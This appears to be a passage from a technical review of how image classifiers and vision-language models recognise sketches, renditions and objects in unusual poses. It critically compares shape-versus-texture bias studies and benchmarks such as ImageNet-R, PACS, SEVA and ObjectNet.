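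A caption in Basart's dissertation describes ImageNet-R as emphasising "shape over texture", which is true of its line drawings but less true of its plush toys and realistic paintings. A plush panda is still black, white and furry, and a careful oil painting of a strawberry has the right colour, shading and seeds. A model could recognise many of these images from the same surface features it uses on photographs.

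A network's overall score on ImageNet-R doesn't show whether it fails on particular styles or does equally well on all of them. For example, if 10,000 of the 30,000 images were line drawings, a network that recognised none of them and 54% of the rest would score 36%, the same as ResNet-50. A network that recognised 36% of the images in every style would also score 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't break their results down by style.

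PACS, an older and much smaller benchmark, does allow such a comparison. It has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and researchers train on three of the media and test on the fourth. Wang and colleagues quote these results for AlexNet:

| Medium held out for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 87.7% |
| Paintings | 63.3% |
| Cartoons | 63.1% |
| Sketches | 54% |

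Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. AlexNet has an advantage on photographs because it had already trained on ImageNet, but that doesn't explain why sketches are harder than paintings and cartoons. Wang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only one of the four media without colour. The penalty they put on local features helped most with sketches, raising accuracy to 62.6%, close to the plain network's accuracy on paintings and cartoons.

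A sketch can be anything from a shaded pencil study to a few strokes. In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) controlled the amount of detail by limiting drawing time. They asked 5,563 people to draw objects from 128 categories, such as lion, banjo and car, and gave each person 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing. People saw a colour photograph as a reminder of what the object looked like, and they could not add text, arrows or backgrounds. Those with less time drew fewer strokes. The dataset contains 89,797 sketches.

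Another experiment measured what people saw in 8,192 of these sketches. Participants chose labels from a list of 1,854 object names and could give up to five per sketch.

| Drawing time | Share of people's labels that were correct | Preference for related meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 0.628 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 0.701 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 0.750 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 0.787 |

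The last column is about 0.5 if labels are spread evenly over all meanings, and approaches 1 if they cluster around the correct one. By this measure, people often came close even when they were wrong. For example, someone might mistake a quickly drawn bull for a buffalo.

These accuracies are much lower than Biederman and Ju's, partly because the scoring pools all the labels people gave. Someone who correctly answers "lion" and then adds four other guesses gets only one label in five right. The list also includes many similar categories. But the drawings are also much worse. About 90% of the participants drew with a mouse or trackpad, and they were not selected for artistic skill, whereas Biederman's line drawings carefully showed an object's main parts. The finding that people recognise drawings as well as photographs applies to careful drawings like Biederman's. A model's error on a four-second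 doodle is usually not a natural failure, because most people would mislabel the doodle too.

The amount of ink in a drawing is also a crude measure of how hard it is to recognize. In another of Biederman's experiments, people saw partial line drawings for 100 milliseconds, for example an airplane reduced from nine parts to a fuselage and two wings. They were still almost 90% accurate when shown only three or four parts of a complex object. But when he erased lines at the points where parts join, so that the remaining lines seemed to run into one another, the objects became unidentifiable. Erasing the same amount from the middle of lines did much less harm. The lines inside an outline also matter. Lawson and Humphreys (1999), in *The Effects of View in Depth on the Identification of Line Drawings*, found that people have more trouble with silhouettes than with line drawings, especially when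 the object points towards or away from the viewer.

### Comparing models with people on graded sketches

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 vision models on the 8,192 sketches that people had labelled. For each model, they trained a linear probe on sketches and tested it on held-out ones. All the models did better on more detailed drawings, and their wrong answers, like people's, tended to be related to the right one.

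Raw accuracy can't show whether the models or the people were better. The probes had trained on dozens of sketches per category and, in effect, chose among 128 names, while the people had no such practice and chose among 1,854. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore tested whether a model succeeds on the same kinds of sketches as people do, such as lions drawn in four seconds, and whether its answers are scattered where people's are.

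By this measure, every model fell well short of the agreement between two groups of people. CLIP was among the best in accuracy and in its match to people. Almost all the others had trained mainly on labelled or unlabelled ImageNet photographs. That fits the idea that varied web images help models recognize sketches, but CLIP also differs from the rest in its use of captions and the size of its training set, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The models all date from 2023 or earlier.

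The same paper looks more directly at what CLIP treats as essential to an object, using a program called CLIPasso. The program starts with a fixed number of pen strokes and adjusts them until CLIP's features for the sketch are close to its features for a photograph. Mukherjee and colleagues used it to sketch each of their 2,048 reference photographs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, then showed the sketches to 1,474 people.

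Overall, people recognised these sketches about as often as human ones. They also gave the 32-stroke sketches much the same range of labels as detailed human drawings, but the labels differed when the sketches had few strokes. Limiting a drawing to four strokes is not the same as limiting it to four seconds, which may explain some of this divergence. Still, a drawing that is as close as possible to a photograph of an object in CLIP's features can suggest other things to people, especially when it has only a few lines.

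## Texture, shape and what models learn about objects

A line drawing of a cat keeps the animal's outline but leaves out its fur. One influential explanation for why classifiers fail on such drawings is that networks trained on ImageNet-1K recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. The best-known evidence comes from pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects.

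### The cue-conflict test

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a 2018 paper on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets covered the same 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The team kept only pictures that all four of its test networks classified correctly.

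The team then used style transfer to repaint the objects with the textures, producing images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these and left out the 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the team mapped their 1,000 classes onto the 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of recognisable answers that follow the shape:

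$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}$$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their ResNet-50 chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the images and the texture's category for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither cue and are excluded from the score.

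Geirhos and colleagues measured these values:

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. People still relied on shape when asked to ignore it. In a control experiment, ten other participants were told to click on the texture instead. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, put these participants' shape bias at about 70%.

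Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise without the model getting much better at shapes. Hermann and colleagues compared an AlexNet trained on ordinary labels with one that learned its features by predicting how far a photograph had been rotated. Shape bias was 29.8% in the first network and 47.0% in the second, mostly because the second recognised fewer textures. Texture answers fell from 41.2% to 24.3% of the images, while shape answers rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%.

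### Repainting ImageNet

To see whether a network could learn to use shape instead of texture, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet-1K photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Because images of the same class get different styles, texture no longer predicts the class, but the outlines of objects mostly survive.

They checked this with BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can only use small squares of the image. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version.

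Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the architecture does not force the network to rely on texture. The retrained network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas a normally trained ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on repainted ones. The comparison favors the retrained network, which started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet.

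However, top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both versions of the images raised it to 74.59%, and further fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought it to 76.72%, slightly higher than the original network's accuracy.

### Would more reliance on shape cure the failures?

These results suggest an argument about renditions:

1. Networks trained on ImageNet-1K rely mostly on texture.
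2. A rendition changes an object's texture and keeps its shape.
3. Networks therefore fail on renditions because the texture is wrong.
4. A network that relies more on shape should therefore do better on them.

When a network trained on photographs misclassifies a pencil outline, the missing texture may not be the cause. The network has hardly ever processed black lines on a white page, and images that unfamiliar might cause errors whichever cue it uses. Geirhos and colleagues recognised this problem. They found that their networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings but didn't consider this decisive, and they designed the cue-conflict images partly to avoid the problem.

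The ImageNet-R results from Hendrycks and colleagues test whether relying more on shape helps. Style-transfer training cut ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.5%, closing only about a tenth of the gap to its error rate on ordinary photographs. The improvement may not come from greater reliance on shape, because a plain ResNet-152 did about as well, and Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 is biased towards texture too.

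Comparing architectures also shows that a higher shape bias does not guarantee better recognition of sketches. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks above, but it labelled only about one sketch in eight correctly in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, with a shape bias of 19.5%, labelled more than one in five correctly.

On ImageNet-A, style-transfer training raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about ten of the 7,500 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues listed heavy reliance on colour and texture among the failures they saw there, with dragonflies as their example. But objects in ImageNet-A's photographs have their natural textures, so a network that learns to disregard texture loses a useful cue, and it may still have trouble with backgrounds and small objects. ResNet-50 also scores so close to zero on this set that a modest improvement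 might not show up.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found similar results in a larger comparison of 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, all without outside data. Higher shape bias correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, with no significant outliers. Only strongly texture-biased models made clear gains on ImageNet-A. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that some texture bias may be necessary to do well on ImageNet-A.

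It seems more likely that the training recipes that do best on ordinary photographs also happen to produce texture-biased networks, and that these are the models past the knee that Taori and colleagues found in ImageNet-A scores. Texture bias alone isn't enough to do well on ImageNet-A. The most texture-biased of the 48 models, with a shape bias of 0.13, did 10.4% worse on it than the best model, whose shape bias was 0.17.

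### Training data and augmentation as the source

Hermann and colleagues asked whether the bias comes from the networks or from the data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, in one run to classify by shape and in another by texture. One set used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. This set gives the fairest comparison because the two cues differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data.

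In another test, architecture had little effect on shape bias. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by local attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way.

How the training pictures were prepared mattered more. Standard training shows the network random crops that cover from 8% to 100% of a photograph. A small crop from a leopard's flank shows the spots but not the animal's outline, so outlines become an unreliable guide to the label. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

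They then returned to random crops and added further changes one at a time. Each row below includes all the changes above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Top-1, ordinary ImageNet | Top-1, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
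| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Hermann and colleagues conclude that people and networks may differ mostly because they see different data. Their table supports this, since the network went from using mostly texture to using mostly shape without any change to its architecture.

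It gives much weaker support to the idea that increasing shape bias fixes failures on sketches. Colour distortion alone raised sketch accuracy by 5.7 points. The later changes together raised shape bias by another 36 points but sketch accuracy by only 2.4, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 6 points. The sketches are black and white, so much of the gain from colour distortion may simply come from the network no longer depending on colour.

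Texture-biased networks also hold more information about shape than their classifications reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on a ResNet-50's last grid of features, before averaging. The probes identified the shape in 66.2% of conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, where chance is 6.25%. Accuracy for shape dropped after averaging. Retraining only the last part of such a network might therefore help it use shape more, though its features would still have been learned from ordinary photographs.

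### Removing one cue at a time

The most direct challenge to the texture account came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They raise three objections to the cue-conflict images:

- The "texture" isn't only texture. An image with the texture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair, along with their colours.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks average evidence over the whole picture, so the texture's category has more area in its favour.
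- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the surroundings white, the networks' bias towards texture was weaker. They considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated. The icons probably explain less, since people leaned towards shape even when told to ignore it.

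Burgert and colleagues weakened a cue and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, meaning the form of individual parts. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same pictures briefly and chose from written category names instead of icons.

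The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
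| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only slightly more than a quarter when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape and that modern training can greatly reduce this dependence.

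Texture mattered more in the paper's results than its title suggests. When texture was weakened, ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network still depended on texture far more than people did.

The treatments also weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the edge structure. So a bigger loss from the shuffle doesn't prove that the network depends more on local shape. Shuffling also creates hard edges between squares that don't appear in normal photographs, and some modern training recipes use augmentations that resemble shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits except the difference in strength, which they treat only as the general difficulty of removing one feature completely.

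### How both results can be true

A conflict test measures whether a network follows shape or texture when the two disagree, and a suppression test measures how well it classifies images when one of them is removed. Suppose a network adds up evidence from both. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 3 points to "cat" and the fur contributes 5, while the highest-scoring other class gets 2. Smoothing away the fur leaves "cat" with 3 points, so the network still answers "cat". Replacing the fur with elephant skin gives "cat" 3 points and "elephant" 5, so the network answers "elephant". If every picture worked like this, the network would have a shape bias of 0% but would lose no accuracy when texture was removed.

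The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern whose statistics are the same across the image as texture, so an image filled with bottles counts. Burgert and colleagues treat the neck of a single bottle as local shape. A network that detects bottle necks will therefore look texture-biased in the first study and shape-reliant in the second.

Neither test settles why sketches are hard to classify. A ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but doesn't recognise most sketches, so smoothing is not a fair imitation of drawing. A sketch removes texture, colour and shading all at once and replaces them with ink lines. The cue tests alter photographs, so their results may not apply to sketches.

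Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. This fits Hermann and colleagues' view that the training data largely determine which cues a network uses.

### Large models and models that use language

Shape bias has risen a lot in larger models. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on about 4 billion labelled images. They call this level previously unseen, though it is below the 96% measured for people.

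ViT-22B also does very well on renditions. With a linear probe on its frozen features, it classified 94.27% of ImageNet-R correctly. But ViT-e, which has less than a fifth as many weights, got 94.33%, so the larger model's extra size didn't improve accuracy on this dataset.

CLIP shows that shape bias and accuracy on renditions are only loosely connected. Gavrikov and colleagues put the shape bias of CLIP's ViT-L/14 version at about 60%, close to that of the last ResNet-50 in Hermann and colleagues' table. That ResNet-50 recognised 30.5% of ImageNet-Sketch, while Djolonga and colleagues list CLIP at 88.9% on ImageNet-R. The two sets differ, and ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, but that hardly accounts for such a large gap, and shape bias can't explain it because the two models have similar amounts.

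Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, usually connect an image encoder such as CLIP's to a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues tested a range of them on the cue-conflict images, including commercial ones such as GPT-4V. In one task the model picked from the 16 category names, and in the other it wrote a short caption. Among models that could do both, shape bias averaged 61.6% on the multiple-choice task and 63.9% on captions. Both averages are much higher than the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and much lower than that of people.

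They take this as a sign that language makes models more biased towards shape than their encoders. But in their own comparison of 11 models whose encoders they could test separately, shape bias was higher than the encoder's in five cases and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The models seem to inherit most of their shape bias from the encoder, and adding a language model seems to raise or lower it slightly.

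The wording of the question also affects shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues asked InternVL-Chat 1.1 for the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for better prompts. These prompts moved the model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. Prompts steered models toward texture more effectively than toward shape. The encoder must therefore pass on information about both cues, though the three models whose probabilities they inspected put almost all their confidence in one answer.

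More recent evidence also links language to the use of shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image encoders on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. It reported that standard encoders mostly followed texture, while those trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. In the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closer to people than any other model, but as with the graded sketches, its training on captions may not be the reason.

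### Neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues looked for single neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. They examined which pictures made each neuron respond most strongly. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume, and to an image of the word "spider", which has neither the texture nor the outline of a spider.

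These have no texture or outline in common, so the neuron must respond to something closer to a topic. CLIP's training encourages this, since a photograph and a drawing of the same character tend to have similar captions. The network may still detect each form separately and combine the results in its late layers. Such a neuron also doesn't show that the model will name an unfamiliar drawing correctly, because famous characters appear on the web in many styles.

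CLIP's response to writing also creates a new kind of cue conflict. When Goh and colleagues attached a handwritten label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person can read the label and still recognize the apple.

Neurons like these don't seem to require a strong shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on images and text together raised the shape bias of vision transformers but not of convolutional networks. Goh and colleagues found the spider neuron in a convolutional network.

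## ObjectNet: everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places

ObjectNet is a test set of photographs commissioned to show everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, such as a frying pan standing on its edge in a bathroom. Few web photographs look like this, because people who post photographs online usually pick an informative angle and a natural setting. The camera's position changes an object's outline. A frying pan, for example, looks like a disc from above and a thin bar from the side.

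### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph things in their own homes. The researchers listed 420 common household objects and dropped those that few people owned or that workers couldn't move, handle safely or agree on, which left 313 classes.

For each picture, the software randomly assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera positions (above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. Workers got a short description of the object and almost never a picture, because a picture might have steered them towards a typical example. Their phone showed a box with labelled sides, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the assigned position, and the box then stayed on the camera screen as a guide. Workers matched its orientation to within about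 20 degrees.

Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. They removed about 23% because workers who didn't have the object had photographed one on a screen, and models recognise such pictures very easily. They also removed the 20% that came from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds. Otherwise, checkers rejected a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so pictures that were merely hard to recognise stayed in.

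ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its pictures to adjust a model's weights. Each picture has a one-pixel red border, which researchers must remove before testing a model. The border marks the picture as a test image, so that anyone who finds it in a training set by reverse image search will know where it came from.

### Choosing the conditions instead of the failures

Unlike ImageNet-A, which collects images that a classifier got wrong, ObjectNet assigned rooms and angles at random before anyone ran a classifier. A model's score is therefore a fair estimate of its accuracy under those conditions. Each image is labeled with its assigned rotation, viewpoint and room, so researchers can compare the conditions in which a model succeeds and fails.

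The conditions are artificial, though. Nobody knows how often a household robot would come across an upside-down chair in a washroom, and an error rate on ObjectNet doesn't predict the error rate in an ordinary home. Randomisation was also imperfect because some objects are hard to balance in certain positions, so the final poses still depend partly on the class.

### The drop in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, all trained on ImageNet. They used the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that match an ImageNet class. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same.

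ResNet-152 classified 29% of the pictures correctly. It recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. In a preliminary test, seven people asked which objects were in a scene answered correctly about 95% of the time.

As a one-time exception to their own rule, the team also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures:

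| ObjectNet training pictures per class | Top-1, 113 shared classes | Top-1, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

On other datasets, eight pictures per class typically add about 37 points. The small gains on ObjectNet suggest that it isn't hard merely because of a quirk of phone cameras or indoor lighting that a network could quickly adapt to. However, retraining only the last layer couldn't have taught the network new features.

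Barbu and colleagues measured how much ResNet-152's accuracy varied with each condition. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 percentage points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that the three together explain much of the drop in accuracy.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of the settings. The team ranked the settings from best to worst within each class and then averaged over the classes, which produces a gap even if the setting makes no difference. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If ResNet-152 recognised 29% of a class's pictures in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst on average. Chance would produce smaller gaps in classes that the network nearly always gets wrong, so some of the reported 15 points may be real. Still, the figure is weak evidence that the room matters,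 and the other two gaps have the same upward bias.

### Cropping to the object

Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that networks trained mostly on pictures of a single object were tested on whole scenes. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures of the shared classes, then ran six networks on both the whole pictures and the boxed regions.

Cropping raised accuracy by about 20 to 30 points for every network. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%, one of the largest gains. Safety pins were easy for nearly all the networks even without cropping, probably because the pictures tend to show one pin in someone's hand.

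These gains are relative to Borji's own whole-picture scores, which were lower than the published ones. He didn't have Barbu and colleagues' code and couldn't find out why. His scores on cropped pictures were only about 10 to 15 points above the published scores. He projects that even a 30-point gain over the published scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet, but subtracting 30 from a drop of 40 to 45 points leaves 10 to 15.

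Clutter could therefore explain between about a quarter and three quarters of the drop. Cropping also enlarges the object, which accounted for about a third of ResNet-50's gain from cropping on ImageNet-A, so part of the improvement isn't due to removing clutter.

Factors other than pose also contribute to the drop that remains after cropping. Borji found images with hands covering socks and shovels, printers in dim light, and pet food that people could identify only by reading the label. Some images were mislabeled, and some classes are hard to tell apart, such as bath towel, full-sized towel and dishrag. He also points out that listing the objects in a scene, as people were asked to do, is a different task from naming one cropped object, so the 95% for people isn't directly comparable.

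Object detectors also perform worse on ObjectNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) used 5,875 ObjectNet pictures in 29 classes shared with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes used to train detectors. EfficientDet, a detector trained on COCO, had an average precision of 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet. Average precision summarises precision and recall, and precision falls when a detector marks an object that isn't labelled. Borji labelled only one object per picture, so correctly detecting a second one may have lowered the score.

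### Turning objects in a computer

Photographs of real homes vary in too many ways to isolate the effect of pose. With 3D models, a program can turn an object while keeping its surface, lighting and background the same.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain grey background. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of the renders correctly from ordinary angles, so it could generally recognise computer-generated images of these objects. When they placed the objects at random positions and angles, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

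The objects varied in position and distance from the camera as well as rotation, so rotation alone may not explain this. Some appeared tiny, and others were too close to fit in the frame. Correct answers were heavily concentrated among objects near the camera.

A second experiment changed one angle or coordinate at a time. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly, the team drew 100 new values for that angle or coordinate and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The median was about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9 for tilting it sideways and 10 for turning it around its vertical axis. Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error. Because these are worst cases close to the starting pose, the error rate for random changes may be a fairer summary. It was 69% for turns around the vertical axis and 83% for forward or backward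 tips.

The errors appeared to transfer to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet's figure is weak evidence that the two networks fail on the same pictures, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. Better evidence is that 27.7% of ResNet-50's errors had the same wrong label as Inception-v3's, which would be very unlikely by coincidence with 1,000 classes.

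Alcorn and colleagues then trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects dropped from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it dropped only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those 30 objects look like from every side, and 30 may be too few for it to learn anything more general.

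Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, ran a gentler and better-controlled version with 38 networks. They took 17 objects that ResNet-50 recognised over 90% of the time when upright and rotated each around one axis at a time, at a fixed distance. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average, and most networks did worst when the object had turned 90 degrees. The worst network lost 45.5 points. The best, an EfficientNet-L2 trained partly on 300 million images, lost 14.5 but still classified a tank on its end as a shield.

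Networks trained on more images generally did better. CLIP was an exception, possibly because it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did worse than the EfficientNet, whose training included rotated pictures, so data volume alone doesn't determine how well a network handles rotation.

The same experiment helps to reconcile these moderate losses with the 3.09% that Alcorn and colleagues measured. When Abbas and Deny combined rotation around all three axes with changes in size, the accuracies roughly multiplied:

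$$P(\text{right when turned and resized}) \approx P(\text{right when turned}) \times P(\text{right when resized})$$

A network that is right 60% of the time on turned objects and 50% of the time on resized ones would be right about 30% of the time on objects that are both turned and resized. Placing the objects awkwardly in the frame would lower its accuracy further.

Classifiers lost much less accuracy on real objects filmed from many sides. On about 10,000 frames from videos in which people walked around an object, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost no accuracy. Such videos show an object's back and sides, but they don't show it upside down.

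### People with and without time to think

Errors on turned objects count as natural failures only if people find the pictures clear. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D models of 51 objects. People and AI models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50% on average.

Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150. Flickering coloured squares then appeared to stop them from processing the image further. All of them later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took two seconds on average.

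| Who answered | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, a contrastive image-text model | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The average is worse than it looks, because a classifier that recognised a third of the turned objects and guessed the rest would score about 67%. People's accuracy falls to that average only when they see a picture for just 40 milliseconds, and even then they make different mistakes. All five networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which they mistook for a lampshade. Which pictures were hard differed less from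 one network to another than between networks and people.

The choice of pictures puts the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-L2 on 180 random rotations of each object, then picked one that it got right and, where possible, one that it got wrong. So the EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test, and the wrong answer was usually the incorrect label that the network had rated most likely. The classifiers scored 80.0% on the rotated pictures that the EfficientNet had got right and 54.2%, barely above chance, on those it had got wrong.

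The researchers put the EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at about 14.5%. Weighting the two scores by that rate gives the classifiers roughly 76% on turned objects. People with no time limit would still do much better, since they scored nearly 100% on both kinds of picture.

The objects also had no background, which helps isolate the effect of rotation but makes the pictures less like real photographs. People had already seen each picture briefly before the untimed test, though this probably made little difference.

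Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about as well as people who had no time limit, and lost only 4.7 points on the pictures that had fooled the EfficientNet. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from having the two names while they process the picture, whereas a classifier computes its 1,000 scores without them. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also given the names and did worse than the average classifier. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

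### The 200 classes that the usual score leaves out

Scores on ObjectNet have risen far above ResNet-152's 29%. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% for its largest model, PE-core G, a contrastive image-text model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images.

Like most published ObjectNet scores, this one covers only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. The restriction made sense for ImageNet-trained networks, which have no output for "dust pan" or "tongs". A model that picks among typed-in names doesn't need it, and the shared classes favour models whose developers tuned them for ImageNet. The same paper therefore also gives scores for all 313 classes:

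| Model | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| PE-core G | 88.2% | 79.0% |

All three models score 9 to 13 points lower on the full set of 50,000 pictures than on the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes. PE-core G's overall score implies about 74% accuracy on the other 200 classes, or slightly more if the longer list of names also lowered its accuracy on the shared ones. InternVL-C drops the most, so PE-core G's lead over it grows from 7.6 to 11.8 points.

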